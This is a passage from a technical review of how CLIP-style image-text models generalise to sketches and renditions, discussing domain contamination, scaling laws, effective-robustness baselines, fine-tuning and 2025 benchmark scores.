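Mayilvahanan and colleagues' claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains is stronger than their results support. An average accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance in tests with hundreds of classes, so a model can learn something about renditions from photographs. When the team added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that CLIP generalises slightly, but much less than researchers had assumed.

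The 17.8% figure also depends on how the test sets were cleaned. The strict classifier kept only 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images, so the cleaned version leaves out many borderline images as well as mislabelled photographs. On the original test sets, the model trained on LAION-Natural averaged 22.0% and the one trained on the mixture with 13 million renditions averaged 40.5%, a smaller gap than on the cleaned sets but still a large one.

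Errors in the filter could affect the result in either direction. Some renditions probably remain in LAION-Natural, since even on the validation set 2% of the images selected as natural were not. Any that remain would make the model look better at generalising than it is. But the strict threshold also discarded more than half of the natural images, and if those were unusually varied, losing them could have lowered accuracy on renditions. This was probably not a serious problem, because training on LAION-Natural gave slightly better results on the cleaned natural sets than training on random LAION images. The labels seem reliable, since two more annotators relabelled 3,000 images and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

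LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition may also show different objects, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for. If web users draw certain animals more often than they photograph them, adding renditions would also add examples of those animals. Some of the gain would then come from seeing more of the objects in the test sets, regardless of style. The gain, averaged over seven test sets, is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

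All the CLIP models in the study used ViT-B/32 and were trained on at most 57 million images, about a seventh as many as OpenAI used. On most of the cleaned sets, training on photographs alone gave about 40% of the rendition accuracy that unfiltered data gave, and this ratio stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million images. That makes a sudden change at 400 million images unlikely but doesn't rule it out. No one outside OpenAI can apply the filter to the original CLIP's training data, so the conclusion about that model depends on its data having resembled LAION.

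The study also looked for the mixture that works best for photographs and renditions together, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, while the plot's caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Only an even split falls in both ranges.

### Whether sketches of some objects help with others

A model that has seen cats in photographs and in sketches, but dogs only in photographs, might still recognise a sketched dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, because the model combines a familiar object with a familiar style for the first time. With this ability, a model trained on web images could better recognise drawings of objects that its training data never shows as drawings.

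Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by controlling which styles and objects CLIP saw in training. They started with ImageNet-Captions and added photographs from DomainNet. To some versions they added other DomainNet styles, such as clip art and paintings, or sketches of selected classes. They kept the training sets at comparable sizes and always tested on sketches of the same held-out classes:

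| Sketches in training | Photographs only | Photographs and other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Other DomainNet classes | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% | 36.9% |

When Kempf and colleagues also included sketches of the tested classes, accuracy reached 44.3%. Adding other styles alone closed over 40% of the gap between 19.5% and this upper limit, even though the model had seen almost no sketches, and adding sketches of unrelated objects closed 70%. A model can therefore get better at recognising sketches without seeing drawings of every object, but it does better still when it has them.

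Sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. The test offers all DomainNet classes as possible answers, so a model that has seen sketches of only some of them may learn to assign every sketch to one of those classes. To remove this shortcut, they instead used ImageNet-Sketch drawings of classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy then rose by about eight points. This supports their explanation, but the change also altered which objects the sketches showed, and that variety could have helped as well.

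The method failed on Quickdraw, DomainNet's set of very simple doodles. In one test, CLIP recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles were in its training data, but only 1.7% from other classes. Kempf and colleagues found that the network used fewer of the same neurons for doodles as for other styles of the same objects. It had apparently learned doodles separately, so training on photographs and paintings of an object did little to help it recognise doodles of that object.

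Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation also explains why CLIP kept most of its accuracy in the 2023 experiment. With the close matches removed, the model could still learn what sketches look like from other drawings and what the objects look like from photographs. But that experiment removed images by similarity, not by class, so some less similar drawings of the same objects probably remained, and CLIP may have learned from those directly.

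Kempf and colleagues' results also qualify the finding that captions don't matter. Both CLIP and ordinary classifiers became more robust as the researchers added styles to the training data, but CLIP stayed ahead. The researchers suggest that its richer captions may be responsible. The models are small, with training sets of roughly half a million to ten million images, but the pattern held for three base collections and for other image networks.

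*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) accepts that domain contamination may explain CLIP's performance and looks for a better way to fine-tune it. An established method, domain-adversarial training, teaches a network to discard any information that reveals an image's style. It did worse on CLIP than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the network lost too much of what it had learned in pretraining. A new method, CLIP-DCA, separates the information used for classification from information about style. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning, especially on the least familiar test sets. But fine-tuning started from the original CLIP, whose web data may already have included those styles, so the improvement doesn't establish that a model can learn to recognise a style it has never seen.

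## Whether accuracy on renditions and sketches rises with general accuracy and scale

As models grow and learn from more data, their accuracy on renditions can rise, their accuracy gap can shrink and their effective robustness can increase. These improvements don't always come together. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models of several sizes on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2.3 billion captioned web images. The table lists the zero-shot accuracy of four of them, from the smallest to the largest:

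| Image network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gap on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5% | 76.5% | 53.7% | 12.8 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% | 80.6% | 56.1% | 14.1 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 87.4% | 63.3% | 11.9 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% | 89.3% | 66.6% | 11.4 points |

Accuracy on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rises by about 13 points, but the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy shrinks by less than two points overall, and it widens from the smallest model to the next smallest. The corresponding gap for ImageNet-R is unknown because Cherti and colleagues don't report accuracy on ImageNet-200. These scores alone are not enough to determine whether effective robustness also rises.

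### More data from the same source

Models trained on the same data tend to fall on one line when their ordinary accuracy is plotted against their accuracy on shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Taori and colleagues tested whether training on more data moves a model above its line. They trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images, and in a second test on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Larger subsets raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but did not change effective robustness, which is how far a model sits above the line.

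ImageNetV2 consists of photographs, so this result doesn't directly cover renditions. Taori and colleagues also note that robustness might begin to improve only with datasets larger than ImageNet, but in their tests a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had slightly negative effective robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) cite a later evaluation of several hundred models in which architecture, training method and training set size mostly made no difference to effective robustness. The pattern doesn't hold on some shifts, where the two accuracies are unrelated or move in opposite directions.

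Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, found a similar pattern in models trained on web data. Accuracy on photographs with particular features, such as an unusual pose or colour, followed the same trend relative to accuracy on photographs overall, whether the models were trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION images.

Two models trained by Cherti and colleagues both use ViT-B/16 and have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. They can also be compared by their average accuracy on five shifted datasets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified.

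| Training images | Images processed, with repeats | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 34 billion | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 61.8% | 48.1% |

The second model trained on nearly 30 times as many different images as the first but was no more robust. This is only one pair of models, and the first trained for much longer, but the result fits the pattern that more images from the same source raise both accuracies together.

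### How the data source changes the line

Changing the source of the training images, by contrast, can raise accuracy on one kind of shift and lower it on another. The two CLIP models compared earlier, trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-400M, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the LAION model is seven points better on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A, however, Mayilvahanan and colleagues list 31.4% for OpenAI's model and 21.6% for the LAION model.

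Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on 5 to 15 million captioned images from each of six sources: Flickr (the YFCC collection), LAION, Conceptual Captions, Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same line. On ImageNet-R, the lines for LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were much higher than the others. Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit was best on ObjectNet. The Reddit images came from forums where people mostly post photographs, so this pattern is as one would expect if a source helps most with the kinds of image it contains.

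When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line fell between the lines for the two sources. Training on all 30 million images from both sources gave almost the same line. As they changed the proportions of the mixture, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Adding a large collection of photographs to a source rich in drawings may therefore lower effective robustness on renditions, even if accuracy rises.

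A well-chosen dataset can also be much smaller. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million images, some from LAION and YFCC, covering 100 classes. Its average accuracy on shifted versions of those classes was comparable to that of OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images. The smaller dataset still had about 24,000 images per class, nearly 19 times as many as ImageNet. So a classifier for a few classes can be robust without hundreds of millions of images, though it may still need many images of each class.

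### What ten times the computation does

Cherti and colleagues also measured how quickly errors fall as training gets larger. They fitted power laws of the form

E = k · C^(−α),

where E is the error rate, C is the total computation used in training, and k and α are constants. A larger α means that the error falls faster. They grouped models by computation and fitted each curve to the best model in each group. OpenCLIP is the open software they used to train CLIP on LAION.

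| Models | Test | α | Effect of 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, LAION data | ImageNet | 0.11 | Error falls by 22% |
| OpenCLIP, LAION data | Five shifted sets | 0.13 | Error falls by 26% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | ImageNet | 0.16 | Error falls by 31% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Five shifted sets | 0.24 | Error falls by 42% |

The percentages in the last column are proportions of the existing error. Multiplying computation by 10 multiplies the error by 10^(−α), which is 0.78 for α = 0.11. With 10 times the computation, an OpenCLIP model with a 30% error on ImageNet and a 50% error on the shifted sets would fall to about 23% and 37%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 14.

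This improvement doesn't require any gain in effective robustness. Both OpenCLIP errors depend on the same C, so combining the two formulas removes it and leaves

E_shifted ∝ E_ImageNet^(0.13/0.11) ≈ E_ImageNet^1.18.

These fits predict a model's shifted error from its ImageNet error alone, and extra computation moves the model along the fitted curve. For OpenAI's models the exponent is 1.5, so their shifted error falls more for the same improvement on ImageNet. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the difference, because the networks and training methods were nearly the same, but the curves for OpenAI's models were fitted to only three networks.

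Larger models also reduce error more on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch, a difference that the average over five sets does not show. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, the error on ImageNet-R falls by 55%, from 23.5% to 10.7%. The error on ImageNet-Sketch falls by only 28%, less than the 34% fall on ordinary ImageNet. The difference may arise because ImageNet-R leaves out the most similar classes.

Computation, model size and dataset size also have to grow together. When ViT-B/32 was trained on 13 billion images, counting repeats, it did slightly worse on ImageNet with LAION-2B than with LAION-400M (62.5% against 63.2%). With 34 billion, it did better with LAION-2B (66.5% against 64.1%).

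Copies of the test images contribute little to these scores. Cherti and colleagues found matches in LAION-400M for 3.8% of the images in ImageNet-R and 5.2% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. Removing these images from the tests changed ViT-H/14's scores by about 0.1 percentage points or less.

### Is ImageNet a fair baseline?

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object to using ImageNet as the only baseline for models trained on other data. On ImageNetV2, models trained on YFCC did better than models trained on ImageNet when the two had equal accuracy on ImageNet, but mostly did worse when they had equal accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Which group seemed more robust therefore depended on which dataset was the baseline.

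They therefore predict shifted accuracy from two baselines:

logit β(x, y) = a₁ · logit(x) + a₂ · logit(y) + b,

where x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on held-out images from the web dataset. To label the web images, they searched the captions for class names. They then compared models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images and on mixtures of both, and fitted the prediction to all of them together. The average effective robustness was:

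| Test set | Training data | ImageNet baseline | ImageNet and LAION baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | −9.5 points | −0.5 points |
| ImageNet-R | LAION | +9.5 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | −7.6 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | LAION | +8.7 points | −1.1 points |

The LAION models have an advantage of about 19 points on ImageNet-R and 16 on ImageNet-Sketch when ImageNet is the only baseline, but the advantage disappears when a second baseline is added. Shi and colleagues also tested larger public CLIP models that they had not used in the fit. Adding the second baseline lowered those models' effective robustness from 39.8 to 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

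Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers once the comparison accounts for what both were trained on. But the held-out LAION images used as a baseline probably include many renditions, as LAION does. Accuracy on them would then partly measure how well a model recognises drawings, so adjusting for it would remove some of the ability that researchers want to explain. The result fits the evidence on domain contamination, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted test sets may now be familiar to web-trained models. These models still label more sketches correctly than ordinary classifiers do. The method also can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP, because it requires access to the training data, which OpenAI hasn't released.

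### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy on photographs but can make it worse at recognising renditions. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned the image networks of their LAION-2B models. Each cell gives accuracy before and after:

| Image network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.2% → 85.5% | 80.6% → 68.8% | 56.1% → 55.4% |
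| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% → 87.3% | 87.4% → 81.7% | 63.3% → 64.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0% → 87.6% | 89.3% → 83.3% | 66.6% → 67.4% |

For the largest model, fine-tuning adds almost ten points on ImageNet but less than one on ImageNet-Sketch, so the gap between the two grows from 11 to 20 points. On ImageNet-R, all three models get worse, though the two larger ones lose less. Further training on labelled photographs does more harm. When Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on 12,000 ImageNet classes and then on the usual 1,000, it scored 78.3% on ImageNet-R and 62.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

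Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet also reduces CLIP's shape bias. This could contribute to the loss, although shape bias alone predicts accuracy on renditions poorly.

Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models have high effective robustness partway through fine-tuning and then lose it, as Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. Ramanujan and colleagues saw no such decline when they fine-tuned models to identify animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. In that task, pretraining on more images made the fine-tuned models more robust to new camera locations. How much robustness models keep therefore seems to depend on the task.

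A method called WiSE-FT preserves more of it by averaging the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − m) · θ_zero-shot + m · θ_fine-tuned.

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and m sets the balance between the original model (m = 0) and the fine-tuned one (m = 1). The average is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run.

Shi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with WiSE-FT on CLIP models that they had pretrained on LAION. With ImageNet as the baseline, the models' average effective robustness was −4.5 points on ImageNet-R and 3.5 on ImageNet-Sketch after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 13.1 and 16.8 after WiSE-FT. With both baselines together, WiSE-FT still led by about five points on ImageNet-R and three on ImageNet-Sketch. Feuer and colleagues note that such methods reduce the loss of robustness but have not fully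 matched OpenAI's zero-shot models.

### Scores in 2025

In April 2025, Bolya, Huang and colleagues, in *Perception Encoder*, compared Meta's new image-text model with earlier ones. All the scores below are zero-shot, and the parameter counts cover only the image network:

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, base | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
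| SigLIP 2, base | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 91.7% | 68.9% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| EVA 18B | 17.5 billion | 83.8% | 95.7% | 74.7% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| CoCa | 1.0 billion | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% |

The largest SigLIP 2 model, from Google, has a gap of 7.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 52 for the standard ResNet-50. But progress at the top has been slow, and CoCa, which Google introduced in 2022, still has the highest ImageNet-Sketch score in this comparison. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the large SigLIP 2 model does as well on renditions as EVA 18B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters.

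The base models of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder repeat the pattern of OpenAI's CLIP and its LAION copy. Their accuracy on ImageNet is almost equal, but SigLIP 2 scores about three points higher on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while Perception Encoder scores seven points higher on ImageNet-A. The two teams used different data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

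Bolya and colleagues argue that better training methods can improve robustness without new data. They changed the training procedure while keeping the dataset and the amount of computation fixed. Finishing the training on higher-resolution images, for example, added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on an average of ImageNet and the five shifted sets. Some of the 1.4-point gain is expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy. Between the smallest and largest LAION-2B models, each point gained on ImageNet came with about 1.5 points on the same average, so a 0.5-point gain would correspond to about 0.75 points. The gain from higher resolution is larger, but it may have little to do with renditions because the average includes ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

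Tu and colleagues also tested LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image network to a language model that can answer questions about pictures. LLaVA did better than CLIP on difficult computer-generated images of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. The models chose from only four classes, so these results can't be compared with scores on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

### Label errors and human accuracy

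Wrong labels make it hard to tell how much classifiers can still improve. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that the largest SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0% on the original ImageNet validation set and 92.9% on a cleaned version. A larger version of OpenAI's CLIP rises from 77.0% to 87.1%. Many apparent errors on ordinary photographs may therefore come from wrong labels, although cleaning can make a test easier if it removes ambiguous images.

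Correcting only the ImageNet score for faulty labels widens SigLIP 2's accuracy gap on ImageNet-Sketch from about 8 points to 15 or 16. That comparison would also be unfair, because ImageNet-Sketch has faulty labels too. On ImageNet-R, the best models get about 1,000 of the 30,000 images wrong, so even a small number of bad labels could account for a noticeable share of those errors.

Human accuracy would provide another reference point. Feuer and colleagues state that people do equally well on ordinary and shifted images. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but both sets consist of photographs, so it doesn't establish how well people would do on sketches of similar breeds.
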